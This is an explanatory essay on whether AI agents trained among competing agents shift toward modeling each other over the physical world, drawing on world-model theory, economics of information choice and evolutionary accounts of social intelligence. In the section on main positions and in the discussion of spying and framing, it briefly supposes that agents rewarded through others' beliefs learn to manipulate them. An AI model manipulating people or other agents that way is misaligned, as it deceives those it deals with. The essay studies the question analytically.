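# Would capable AI agents come to model each other more than the physical world?

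## What the question asks

An AI agent that trades grain can profit from studying the weather, because grain prices depend on the harvest, and the harvest depends on rain and heat. It can also profit from studying other traders, because prices depend on what they buy and sell. It might learn, for example, who holds large stocks and who tends to panic when prices fall. Both kinds of study use the same limited training and computing power. As more of its competitors become capable AI agents, the agent may devote more of these resources to studying them, and its understanding of the weather may or may not suffer.

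A forecast of rain does not affect the rain, but a forecast about traders may stop being accurate once the agent acts on it. If rivals notice that the agent buys ahead of dry spells, they can buy earlier, and the pattern it had learned disappears. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites this effect of predictions on behavior as one reason for caution about modeling whole societies.

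### Basic terms

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in observations, makes decisions and acts to satisfy an objective. The agent's environment is whatever it observes and acts on. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high reward more likely. For the grain trader, the reward might be the day's profit. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy. In self-play, developers train an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

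Theory of mind is the ability to infer another agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. In the classic test, a story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Anyone who can distinguish Sally's belief from the facts will predict that Sally will look for it in the basket.

"World model" is harder to define. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world moves from state to state, but says the term can also apply to small, clearly bounded social systems such as a team. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader and more exact definition. An environment has a transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that it moves to state s′ when the agent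 takes action a in state s. A world model is any approximation of that function with bounded error, so it covers whatever the environment contains, including traders.

Physical modeling means predicting how the non-agent world behaves, including how it responds to one's own actions. Social modeling means predicting what other agents believe, want or will do, and how they will respond.

Researchers have long disputed whether a capable agent needs a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that it does, under certain conditions. Suppose an agent can pursue a wide range of goals, each a chain of up to n sub-goals, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. Then each transition probability P can be estimated from the agent's policy alone, with an error no larger than √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))). For a flawless agent (δ = 0) and chains of 51 sub-goals, the estimate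 of a transition with probability one half is accurate to within 0.1. For rare events, the possible error is larger relative to the probability. If a drought has a true probability of 1%, the error can be about two percentage points, so the agent could treat the drought as impossible and still meet the conditions of the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomize, though randomizing makes the recoverable model less accurate.

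So an agent that must keep achieving many different physical goals needs to model the physical world. The theorem doesn't show this for an agent that only has to make a profit. It also assumes that transition probabilities stay fixed over time, which they don't when traders learn. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this problem in practice, where partners change what happens next in ways that simple prediction treats as noise.

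### Three senses of drift

Drift is a shift in an agent's capability toward social modeling under optimization pressure. Optimization pressure is any process, such as training or market competition, that favors agents with higher scores. The term "drift" covers three separate claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The most alarming possibility is displacement, in which better social modeling causes physical modeling to get worse or stop improving. To test for it, a researcher could give two copies of one agent the same weather records and the same amount of training, but have the first trade against rivals that adapt and the second against rivals that follow fixed rules. Both copies would then forecast rainfall. Displacement has occurred if the first copy's forecasts got worse or stopped improving while the second's kept improving. If the two forecast equally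 well, the displacement claim fails for that market. If the first copy still improves, but more slowly than the second, that would show a milder effect, in which modeling rivals takes some training effort away from modeling the weather.

The second copy is needed to test the causal claim, since a forecaster may stop improving for reasons that have nothing to do with rivals. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a system generalizes in the physical world, and that a better architecture or more computing power cannot raise that limit. If that is right, we should expect physical skill to plateau when the training data lacks that diversity, whether or not other agents are present.

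A weaker claim is faster growth, meaning that both kinds of modeling improve but social modeling improves more. Testing it requires a way to measure each kind. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built such measures for language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rate each test question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, including mind modeling, spatio-physical reasoning, logical reasoning and quantitative reasoning. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The Sally and Anne story might rate 4 for mind modeling and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

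Points on the social and physical scales can't be compared directly. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), who work with similar ratings in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, warn that a level 4 on one capability is not equivalent in absolute terms to a level 4 on another. A rise of one point in social ability and half a point in physical ability is therefore weak evidence that social ability grew more. Comparing the two copies of the trader is more informative. If adaptive rivals raise the social score above the control's and leave the physical score level with it, growth has tilted toward the social side whatever the units. If they raise only the physical score, or neither, the claim is wrong for that case. If they raise both, the answer again depends on how the units compare, and people can reasonably disagree.

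An uneven profile of abilities at a single moment is not evidence of drift in either of these senses. Prunty and colleagues profiled six models from Google and OpenAI and found social cognition among the strongest abilities, averaging 4.08 on their logarithmic scale. Object permanence, the grasp that things persist while out of sight, came last at 0.29, though it is also the ability their method separates least cleanly from the others. These figures do not measure change over time, or the difference between models that trained among other agents and models that did not. Zhou and colleagues do compare kinds of model, and in their sample of 15, now dated, the models that reason step by step did better on both logic and mind modeling. This hints that social and formal skill can rise together, but it rests on only about 300 questions that call for mind modeling.

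Carry-over concerns habits more than knowledge. An agent that learned to deal with other agents applies the same habits to problems that involve no other agents. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a way to make this precise. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, it describes any system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which optimizes something. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behavior.

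The starting assumption matters a good deal. Suppose a sudden jump in prices is three times as likely if a storm caused it as if a rival did. After seeing the jump, an observer who began at even odds would give the rival a 25% chance, while one who began 90% sure of a rival would still give it 75%. Long training in a market full of scheming rivals could plausibly leave an agent as suspicious as the second observer.

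To test for carry-over, researchers could give problems with no other agent in them, such as scheduling irrigation, to both copies of the trader. They would then look for precautions that make sense only against an opponent, such as changing plans at random to avoid being predictable. Carry-over has occurred if the copy that faced adaptive rivals takes such precautions and the control does not. A test of physical knowledge could miss this effect, because an agent might answer every question about rainfall correctly and still trade as though a storm were an opponent's bluff.

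### Why "social or physical" is not a full division

Mathematics fits neither half, since a proof involves neither other agents nor the physical world. Code is similar, and Chu and colleagues give it a separate digital regime because anyone can run a program and compare the output with the prediction. Their other regimes are the physical, the social and the scientific. Somewhat surprisingly, they class weather as scientific, because models of the atmosphere have to learn from measurements and be tested against them, whereas a physics engine can check whether a predicted collision is possible. That distinction matters little for the grain trader, since rain is part of the non-agent world either way.

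Formal tasks (mathematics, logic, code) need their own category, or the tests above will give wrong results. If a developer moves training time from videos of moving objects to programming problems, physical skill may stall even though no other agent is involved. An observer who used only social and physical categories might attribute the stall to social pressure.

The other difficulty is that agents are part of each other's environment. The transition function that Richens and colleagues define does not distinguish between wheat that fails to grow and a rival who refuses to sell. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) divides a robot's task into a physical world model and a "mental world model" of the people around it. This is a sensible way to build a robot, but the two models depend on each other. To predict a trader who watches the rain, the agent has to predict the rain, or at least what the trader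 believes about it.

It is also not always clear what counts as another agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the answer depends on choices the observer makes, such as where to draw the boundary around a system and which variables to treat as causes. If a rival's program always sells at the same price, a trader can model it as a vending machine. If the rival replaces it with a program that learns, the trader may have to work out what goal the new program is pursuing, even if the hardware is identical. Whether modeling is social therefore depends partly on how one predicts a thing, as well as on what the thing is.

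### Social intelligence as performance among others

Everyday definitions of social intelligence mention getting along with people, which is hard to measure in a trading program. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, define it instead as expected performance in a set of environments that contain other agents. An agent that is friendly and earns nothing scores badly. Slightly simplified in notation, their formula for an agent π is

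Υ(π) = Σ_μ w(μ) · Σ_i w(i, μ) · Σ_l w(l) · R_i(μ[l ← π])

Here μ is an environment, such as a particular grain market; i is the seat the agent takes in it, such as buyer or seller; l is a line-up of agents in the other seats; and R_i is the average reward the agent can expect there. The tester chooses each weight w.

The paper calls social intelligence a relative property because the score depends on those weights. If a trader averages a reward of 0.6 against traders who follow fixed rules and −0.2 against traders who adapt, it scores 0.52 when the fixed-rule line-up counts for 90% of the total and −0.12 when the adaptive line-up does, and neither score is more correct than the other. Self-play is an extreme case. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, an agent's average score against an exact copy of itself is zero over all seats, however good it has become,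 so measuring its progress requires other opponents.

Choosing those opponents is difficult. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) points out that doing well among bacteria or sea sponges is hardly what anyone means by social intelligence. But to pick suitably intelligent agents, a tester must already have measured their intelligence. The paper discusses a proposal that avoids this circularity by working in stages. The tester starts with mostly very simple agents, lets them interact, replaces those that score poorly, and uses each generation as the test population for the next. The paper describes the full procedure as apparently intractable, so in practice testers approximate it with whatever agents they have.

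The presence of other agents does not by itself make a task social either. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents in separate, identical mazes who each receive the average of their two results. Their rewards are perfectly correlated, but neither agent influences what the other does. The researchers therefore also ask for measurements of how much an agent's actions and rewards each change when the tester replaces the other agents with different ones.

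Even in a market that passes both checks, the formula counts reward from any source, which matters for drift. A trader could beat every rival through better rainfall forecasts alone and still earn a high score for social intelligence. The paper acknowledges this problem and calls for tests in which general ability is not enough. Until such tests exist, a rising score among other agents shows that an agent is winning, but not what it has learned.

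### The main positions

Researchers disagree about what pressure from other agents does. Some think it drives general intelligence, as the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed for primates and the AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested for agents that train together. Others expect it to produce manipulation, because an agent whose reward depends on what others believe can gain by tampering with their beliefs. A third group thinks physical or formal tasks drive general intelligence more strongly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* emphasizes varied experience of the physical world, while other researchers emphasize mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The first two views are compatible, since learning to outwit rivals could make a trading agent both more generally capable and more manipulative.

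## When knowing other agents pays more than knowing the world

Two AI grain traders in the same market can need to predict different things. One buys wheat and stores it until after the harvest, so its profit depends mostly on the weather. The other has to sell tomorrow, so its profit depends mostly on what other traders will pay then. If training rewards profit, it should favor modeling the physical world in the first trader and modeling other traders in the second. A simple economic model shows how strong each incentive is and what it depends on.

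### A payoff with two targets

An agent chooses an action a, such as the price at which it will trade wheat. Let θ be the state of the world, here the price that the coming harvest will justify, and let m be the average action of the other agents. The agent wants to minimize the loss

(1−r)(a−θ)² + r(a−m)²

The weight on matching the others, r, is close to 0 for the trader that stores wheat and close to 1 for the trader that sells tomorrow. Hellwig and Veldkamp (2006) use this loss in *Knowing What Others Know* to study what agents choose to learn. Economists call such games beauty contests, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers pick.

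To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the other traders are right about the harvest on average but share an error, perhaps because they all read the same flawed crop report. Then m = θ + e, where e has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the agent starts with a flat prior on θ, meaning it considers every value equally likely.

An agent that knows only θ does best by choosing a = θ. It loses nothing on the first term and re² on the second, so its expected loss is r. An agent that knows only m chooses a = m and expects to lose 1−r. An agent that knows both chooses the weighted average (1−r)θ + rm, which equals θ + re. It misses θ by re and m by (1−r)e, so its expected loss is (1−r)r² + r(1−r)², which simplifies to r(1−r).

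| Expected loss if the agent knows | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the state of the world, θ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| only the others' average action, m | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| both | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

For an agent that already knows θ, learning about the others cuts the loss from 0.20 to 0.16 at r = 0.2, and from 0.80 to 0.16 at r = 0.8. In general, the reduction is r². For an agent that already knows m, learning θ reduces the loss by (1−r)². The two reductions are equal at r = 0.5, and above that point learning about the others reduces the loss more. The remaining loss of r(1−r) can't be removed by learning more, because the two targets differ.

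Under a flat prior, an agent that knows neither θ nor m has an unlimited expected loss, so the first one it learns is worth far more than the second. Knowing m is a decent substitute for knowing θ here only because the other traders have studied the harvest themselves. For the same reason, some agents copy others to avoid the work of learning.

The gain from modeling other agents is r² times the variance of their average error. If they make no error, m equals θ, so an agent that knows the world already knows what they will do, and modeling them adds nothing even at a high r such as 0.8. If 100 traders make independent errors of variance 1, their average error has a variance of only 0.01, and the gain at r = 0.8 is 0.0064, compared with 0.64 if they all made the same error. Copies of a single AI model would plausibly make similar errors, which don't average out. A trader may therefore have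 more reason to study its rivals in a market of near-identical agents than in an equally large market of varied ones.

### How the value of knowledge depends on what others know

The illustration takes the others' knowledge as given. In the full paper (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2009), Hellwig and Veldkamp let every agent decide how much to learn, at a cost. They find that agents who want to act alike also want to know what the others know, while agents who want to act differently prefer information that the others lack. All the information in their model is about the state of the world, so no agent studies another agent directly.

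*Information Choice Technologies* (Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp, 2012) illustrates the effect with a case in which each agent can either pay a fixed cost to learn θ exactly or pay nothing and act on θ's long-run average. If θ has a variance of 1, learning it is worth (1−r)² when nobody else does, because the others all stay at the average, and 1 when everybody else does, because their actions move with θ. At r = 0.8, knowing the harvest is therefore worth 0.04 to a trader when no others know it and 1 when all the others do. If learning it costs 0.5, the market can settle with either every trader learning it or none.

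When r is negative, agents gain by acting differently from the others. For example, a crop earns a farmer more when fewer neighbors plant it. At r = −0.5, learning θ is worth 2.25 if nobody else learns it and only 1 if everybody does. Hellwig and Veldkamp attribute the difference to how the others' actions change with the state. A forecast of high wheat prices is a reason to plant more wheat, but if the neighbors have seen it, they will plant more too, which is a reason to plant less. These reasons partly cancel, so the forecast matters less to the decision.

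Agents that want to act differently from each other still benefit from knowing about each other's mistakes. In the earlier illustration, the gain from knowing m as well as θ is r², which is the same at r = −0.5 as at r = 0.5. A farmer who wants to plant what the neighbors don't can profit from knowing that they misread the forecast.

Wanting to match others also affects which facts about the world are worth learning. Hellwig and Veldkamp imagine agents choosing which pages of a newspaper to read. For agents that want to match, a page that everyone reads helps to predict both the state of the world and the other readers, while a page that nobody else reads helps only with the state. In their model, when all readers of a page share the same errors, one more page that nobody else reads is worth (1−r)² times as much as the last page that everyone reads, or 4% at r = 0.8. A trader that wants to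 match others might therefore follow the official crop report closely and ignore soil-moisture data that no rival uses. It would then seem good at modeling the physical world if tested on the report, but poor if tested on soil.

Hellwig and colleagues show that a clearer signal about the state of the world can leave an agent worse off, because it contains less of the error that the others share. A forecast that corrects the mistakes in the crop report, for example, is less useful for predicting how traders who believe the report will act. *Impacts of Public Information* (2022) finds that more precise public information leads agents in a group to gather less of their own, and that their total information about the state falls if and only if they want to match each other. This comes close to displacement, because agents that share a source can plausibly predict each other better while knowing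 less about the world.

### When agents can study each other

Hellwig and Veldkamp's agents can learn about each other only through the state. *Unrestricted information acquisition* (Denti, 2023) removes that limit. Players have an incentive to learn the state and also what the others know, because the others act on what they know. Denti compares players whose signals can depend only on the state with players whose signals can also depend, in any way they choose, on the signals of others. In the main application, the cost of a signal is proportional to how much it reduces uncertainty about the state and the other players' signals taken together.

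The difference shows up in investment games. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to build a grain terminal at a new port. A firm that builds earns θ if the other builds too and θ−1 if it builds alone, and a firm that stays out earns 0. When θ is between 0 and 1, each firm does best by matching the other's choice. The economist Ming Yang showed that if firms can learn only about θ, more than one outcome remains possible even when information is easy to get. The firms might both build whenever θ is above 0.2, or only when it is above 0.9.

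If the firms can also learn about each other, Denti proves that only one cutoff remains as information becomes very cheap, and in this example it is 0.5. At θ = 0.7, a firm that stays out while the other builds gives up 0.7, whereas a firm that builds alone loses 0.3. Each firm therefore takes more care to avoid staying out when the other builds than to avoid building alone. This makes building safer for both, so both build. Below 0.5, the same reasoning leads both to stay out. Modeling each other here solves a problem that modeling the physical world could not, since the firms would be unsure what to do even if they knew θ precisely.

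An earlier version of the work, Denti (2015), *Games with Unrestricted Information Acquisition*, comes closest to predicting displacement. As information becomes easier to acquire in these games, players learn more and more about each other "at the expense of learning about the state". Part of this trade-off is built into the model, which assumes that a signal that tracks both the state and the other players is harder to acquire than one that carries the same information about the state alone. The result shows where agents put their effort when they have to economize on information, but not whether AI training forces them to do so.

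Denti also finds that the incentive to learn about others weakens as a game gets larger and each player matters less. With very many small players, the state of the world can determine average behavior, so a player can predict the crowd by studying the world. The same averaging shrank the gain from modeling 100 independent traders. However, large games where players want to match also have equilibria in which they coordinate on learning about each other. With the same cost of information, Denti finds no such equilibria where players want to differ. In some networks, a few central players can also keep everyone watching them. Modeling other agents should therefore be more useful in a grain market with three dominant buyers than in one with thousands of small buyers.

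Denti describes a game in which one player wants only to match the state of the world and a second wants only to match the first. The first player has no reason to study the second, and the second has no reason to study the state except as a clue to the first. When information is easy enough to acquire, no arrangement in this model satisfies both players' incentives. The example shows that a payoff can reward modeling another agent and nothing else, but it doesn't predict how such a pair would behave.

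### Self-fulfilling study, espionage and manipulation

When one agent starts to study more, others may have more reason to do the same. In *Expectation Conformity in Strategic Cognition*, Pavan and Tirole (2026) analyze games in which players first choose, unseen and at a cost, what to learn or what to let others learn, and then play. They say that expectation conformity holds when a player gains more from changing this choice if others expect the change and make a corresponding one themselves. Where it holds, there are costs at which the same players could settle on either of two patterns of study. Where it fails for every pair of patterns, there is at most one equilibrium, whatever the costs.

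Two-player constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs before the cost of study always add up to the same total, can have two equilibria only in a narrow case. Pavan and Tirole prove that the two players' incentives to conform sum to zero or less. Two equilibria can exist only if neither incentive is negative, so both must be zero. Each player is then indifferent between the way it studies in one equilibrium and the way it studies in the other.

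In Pavan and Tirole's example, a state ω is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each player picks 1 or −1 and receives its own choice minus its opponent's, multiplied by ω. Learning ω costs a player 1 and raises the amount it expects to receive by exactly 1. There is an equilibrium in which both players learn ω and each ends up with −1, and another in which neither learns it and each ends up with 0. Pavan and Tirole call the first a "cognitive trap".

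The choice between these equilibria disappears if the cost of learning changes slightly. At a cost of 1.1, neither player learns. At 0.9, both learn regardless of what they expect each other to do, and each ends up 0.9 worse off than if neither had. So constant-sum games can still produce wasteful races to learn, but these races don't depend on the players' expectations of each other. (Whether a player needs to model its opponent at all is a separate question, which depends on equilibrium play.) The theorem applies only to two-player games, so it does not cover a market with many traders. Pavan and Tirole construct constant-sum games with more players in which patterns of learning are self-fulfilling.

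With the two-target loss, players who want to match each other may each study the state because they expect the other to. The paper's supplement separates what another player does from what that player expects. If the value of learning the state is scaled to 1 when the other player does not learn it, Pavan and Tirole's formulas give, at r = 0.5, a value of 2.25 when the other player learns it but expects to be the only one, and 4 when the other player expects both to learn it. The second value is higher because a player who expects both to learn responds more strongly to the state. At r = −0.5 the values are 0.25 and 0.44, so the other player's learning lowers the value of learning the state in both cases.

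Part of this pattern reverses in the supplement, where each player receives a noisy reading of the state and can pay to spy on the other's reading. As one player spies more, spying becomes more valuable to the other if they want their actions to differ, and less valuable if they want them to match. This is because a player that spies relies less on its own reading, so that reading becomes a poorer guide to its actions. This hurts a spy that wants to match those actions, but helps one that wants to differ, because it can use the reading without ending up close to the other player.

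This suggests that agents race to study the world in some situations and race to study each other in different ones. Traders who follow one another may all study the same harvest forecasts. Producers who each want to supply what the others don't may have more reason to spy on each other, especially if they expect to be spied on.

Expecting manipulation can also increase the incentive to manipulate. Pavan and Tirole model a seller that frames a product so that a buyer is more likely to remember good information about it. As an invented example, suppose that quality is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and that the buyer never remembers bad reviews. If the buyer also expects to forget every good review, remembering nothing is uninformative, and the buyer's estimate of quality stays at 0. If the buyer expects framing to bring good reviews to mind 80% of the time, remembering nothing suggests low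 quality, and the estimate drops to about −0.67. A remembered good review then raises the estimate by about 1.67 instead of 1, which gives the seller more reason to manipulate, even if neither of them knows any more about the product.

### From chosen information to trained policies

Apart from one case in Pavan and Tirole's supplement, these models assume rational agents that know the rules of the game and acquire information when it is worth the effort. Training instead adjusts a whole policy toward higher reward, and no step compares how hard it is to learn a fact about rainfall with how hard it is to learn one about a rival.

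The basic payoff argument still holds despite this difference, because it depends only on the loss. If a policy ignores a predictable error that the other agents share, its loss could be r² lower, and any training method that reliably reduces average loss will tend to find that improvement. This requires that the agent can observe something that reveals the error, and that the error stays predictable after the agent starts to exploit it.

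Denti proves a result that applies especially well to trained policies. If a player's payoff depends on the state and the others' actions only through some combination of them, the player should learn about that combination and ignore everything else. In the illustration, the combination is θ + re. An agent that knew only this number would lose r(1−r), the same as an agent that knew θ and m separately. At r = 0.8, its best estimates of θ and m would have error variances of 0.64 and 0.04. At r = 0.2, the two variances swap. A researcher who tested the r = 0.8 agent would conclude that it understood traders well and the harvest badly, although it had never formed a separate model of either.

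The all-or-nothing outcomes are less likely to hold if training has no fixed cost. In the fixed-cost example, a market where nobody studies the weather is stable because studying costs more than the 0.04 it would gain. Without that cost, agents should learn to study the weather given enough training, though they could easily miss such a small improvement if rewards are noisy or training is short. The theory then predicts that agents who ignore the weather will learn about the physical world slowly, which is a weaker claim than that they will never learn.

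The players in Pavan and Tirole's model respond to what they think others know. A trained policy can respond the same way without forming such beliefs, if the opponents it trained against had that knowledge. For example, an agent that trained against spies may already act like a player that expects spying. This effect should weaken when the agent meets opponents unlike those it trained with.

Denti's exact predictions, such as the cutoff of 0.5, depend on a particular cost of information, and there is no good reason to think that training imposes it. Denti does point out that, in a special case, the predicted behavior matches the long-run outcome of a process from evolutionary game theory in which players keep adjusting to one another with some randomness and never choose information. That case requires that everyone knows the state and that players start out equally inclined toward each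 action, so the match is only a hint that the result extends to learning systems.

A race can also reverse if the players are not fully rational. The supplement includes a game in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other, and each player chooses how many steps of "what will they do if I do this" to work through. Pavan and Tirole find that thinking further ahead helps a player less when the opponent also does so. A player that adds a few steps, but too few to reach the opponent's actual choice, may do worse. Limited reasoners could therefore stop modeling each other at a fairly shallow depth.

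The payoff model gives a reason to expect social modeling to grow faster when r is above 0.5 and the other agents make shared, predictable errors. It doesn't by itself suggest that social modeling would displace knowledge of the world, because that knowledge keeps some value for any r strictly between 0 and 1, and an agent with capacity to spare would learn both. Displacement also requires a shortage of training time or capacity, which Denti's model builds into the cost of information.

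In some settings, the best way to predict a rival is to learn more about the world, so the two kinds of knowledge do not always compete. In another model from the supplement, players learn facts about the world in a fixed order, and some learn more of them than others. Pavan and Tirole show that a player who has learned more facts can predict exactly what a less informed player will do, because the less informed player's behavior follows entirely from facts they both know.

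## What the evolution of intelligence suggests

Like AI training, natural selection favors whatever makes an individual more successful, without anyone deciding what is worth learning, whereas the players in economic models make that decision themselves. Many researchers think that humans became so intelligent mainly by dealing with other humans. If they are right, pressure from other agents has produced a large rise in capability at least once, and we can ask what happened to physical skill during that rise.

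This claim is called the social intelligence hypothesis. The main alternatives are ecological hypotheses, which, according to *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (2025), focus on the challenges of finding food. Much of the evidence concerns brain size, because researchers can measure it in skulls and fossils. But a bigger brain could help an animal deal with rivals, find food or both, so evidence about why brains grew only indirectly shows which abilities improved.

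### Humphrey's argument

In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) asked why apes are so clever when their lives seem so easy. Apes solve hard reasoning problems in laboratories, but Humphrey knew of no chimpanzee in the wild that had used its full reasoning ability on a practical problem. Gorillas in the Virunga mountains seemed to do little except eat, sleep and play. Natural selection tends to remove abilities that burden an animal without helping it, so this intelligence presumably had some other use.

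Humphrey first argues that practical problems stop rewarding extra intelligence fairly early. Chimpanzees fish for termites by pushing probes into the mounds. When a researcher, Teleki, tried this, he could not work out in advance which probe to use or where to insert it. He had to learn by trial and error or by copying an experienced chimpanzee. An animal that can copy a technique doesn't need to be able to invent it. Humphrey compares such problems to a school exam, on which even Einstein could not score more than 100%.

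Social problems have no fixed limit on how hard they can get, because they change as an animal tries to solve them. A female monkey that tries to get close to a male while he grooms another female has to consider how both of them will respond, and what she will do then. If there are three possible responses at each of four steps, she faces 81 possible sequences. Her information about the others is also ambiguous and soon out of date, partly because of her own actions.

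The last step is what Humphrey calls an evolutionary "ratchet". An animal's social rivals belong to its own breeding population. If cleverness brings social success, and social success brings more offspring, any heritable trait that helps an animal outwit others will spread, and the next generation will face cleverer rivals. Termite mounds, by contrast, don't become harder to fish in when chimpanzees become cleverer. Humphrey expected the process to stop when settling a social dispute took more time than the animals could spare.

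In this account, practical knowledge helps create the social problems. Young animals need years among experienced elders to learn how to find food, so the group contains parents, dependents, cousins and grandparents who compete for food and mates.

In a postscript, Humphrey acknowledged that the hypothesis was hard to test. It implies that species with more complex societies should be more intelligent. Wolves may be less intelligent than their social complexity would predict, and orangutans may be more intelligent, but researchers had no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence.

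### The cost in time, and bargaining with nature

The argument comes closest to displacement when it considers time, because an animal that is busy with others is not finding food. Humphrey reasons that an animal that spends all morning on unproductive socializing must be at least twice as productive in the afternoon. More generally, an animal that socializes for a fraction s of its day must be 1/(1−s) times as productive for the rest. It must be a third more productive if it socializes for a quarter of the day, and four times as productive if it socializes for three quarters.

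Complex societies should therefore evolve only where better technique greatly increases the return on work. Chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania became much less sociable in a year of poor harvest, and Humphrey guessed that they could not spare the time. On this view, social life takes time from practical work and has to improve practical skill enough to make up for the lost time. The grain trader has less need to improve its practical skill, because outguessing its rivals earns money directly. It could neglect the weather for as long as other traders' mistakes remained profitable.

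Humphrey also describes something very like carry-over. If human thinking is suited mainly to dealing with people, humans should tend to treat things as though they could be persuaded. People pray for rain and offer sacrifices, although nature cannot be bargained with. Humphrey sees the same habit in a gambler who keeps betting on red because red has kept losing, as though the roulette wheel would eventually give in. In another example, the psychologist Peter Wason found that people asked to discover a mathematical rule in his experiments typically tried to replace it with one of their own.

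These examples fit the idea but don't test it. A gambler who misunderstands probability would place the same bets without any thought of persuading the wheel. The examples also don't compare people who have had more practice dealing with others to people who have had less, as a test of carry-over would need to.

The habit can also be useful. A gardener adjusts watering and pruning to how the plants are growing, and this care in turn affects their growth. Humphrey suggests that agriculture and chemistry may have begun with a "fortunate misapplication of social intelligence". An AI agent that expected a reaction to everything it did might likewise be good at managing an irrigated field but poor at forecasting rain, since only the field responds to its actions.

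### When nature stops being the main obstacle

The ratchet could operate in any social species, so it doesn't explain why intelligence grew so much more in humans than in other apes. *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* (Flinn, Geary and Ward, 2005) develops an answer proposed by the biologist Richard Alexander. In Alexander's words, early humans became "their own principal hostile force of nature". As they got better at dealing with predators, climate and hunger, their survival and reproduction came to depend less on nature and more on other humans.

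Ecological dominance, in this sense, means that selection by outside causes has weakened relative to selection by members of the same species. Kudzu, a fast-spreading vine, is highly successful but not ecologically dominant, because it is still shaped mostly by outside conditions. Ecological dominance is the closest biological analogue to the claim that AI agents would come to model each other more than the physical world. By this analogy, the agents would first have to largely master the physical world.

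Such a race can continue for a long time, because even if everyone gets cleverer, each individual still gains by being cleverer than the rest. Dominance also removes the usual checks. A male guppy with a bigger, brighter tail attracts more mates but also more predators, which limits how far tails can evolve. Flinn and colleagues argue that human social complexity had no such limit, and that better-organized groups probably also coped better with nature.

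Flinn and colleagues' model implies that ecological dominance should increase before or alongside brain size, and that intelligence should grow most in rich environments with dense populations. The fossils offer some support. Diet improved and brains grew somewhat around 1.8 million years ago, when *Homo erectus* appeared, and brain size shows no obvious relation to climate. But Flinn and colleagues admit that better diet also fits the view that hunting and foraging drove intelligence, and that the data often don't allow a strong or direct test.

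Flinn and colleagues expect abilities that evolved for social life to help with finding food as well, which would increase ecological dominance and then intensify social competition. Their model does not predict that thinking about other people would displace thinking about the physical world. Humans went on to make spears and bows and to domesticate plants. If the account is right, social pressure improved how humans dealt with the physical world.

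Mastering the physical world may not be enough to make AI agents shift to modeling each other. In the two-target payoff, traders who all forecast the harvest perfectly gain nothing by studying each other. Other agents become the main obstacle only if they stay hard to predict for another reason, such as hidden plans or conflicting aims. Rival human coalitions plausibly met that condition, but a market of similar trading programs might not.

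### How long an arms race lasts

In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, Gavrilets and Vose (2006) built a simulation to find out whether such a race could happen and how it would unfold. In populations of 50 to 150, males compete for mates using social strategies that they invent or learn from others. Genes control learning ability, which runs from 0 to 1, and cerebral capacity, which determines how many strategies a brain can hold. Both start at zero, and raising either lowers an individual's chance of survival. More advantageous strategies tend to be more complex and harder to learn. Males who know more and better strategies win more contests, and in the standard setting a male who wins every contest fertilizes ten females.

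Almost nothing happens for thousands of generations. During this dormant phase, learning ability and capacity are each purely a disadvantage to an individual that lacks the other. The race begins only when both traits persist in the population long enough for individuals to start learning useful strategies from each other. With realistic settings, this takes roughly 5,000 to 25,000 generations.

In the cognitive explosion that follows, each gain in ability lets males learn more strategies and win more mates, and abilities reach high levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations. In the final saturation phase, the disadvantages of large brains stop further growth.

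Because of the cost, learning ability settles at an intermediate level, where lower survival balances the gain in mates, while capacity ends up near the maximum that the simulation allows. Both traits fall moderately when winning brings fewer mates. In one setting with a maximum capacity of 64, Gavrilets and Vose cut the number of mates from 20 to 5 for a male who wins every contest. Average capacity fell from 57.0 to 47.5 and learning ability from 0.36 to 0.30, about a sixth in each case.

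Surprisingly, the strategies in the population became simpler during the explosion, even though the race produced brains that held many of them. A complex strategy helps its user more, but a simple one spreads faster because it is easier to learn. The simulation contains no physical problems, so it can't show what a social race would do to physical skill.

How long an arms race lasts may depend on the kind of ability involved. *An arms race between producers and scroungers* (Arbilly, Weissman and colleagues, 2014) models animals that search for food and others that steal what the searchers find. Arms races were short and had little effect on cognition when stealing and preventing theft required separate abilities, but they were stable and long-lasting when one general ability helped with both, perhaps because such an ability is useful in either role.

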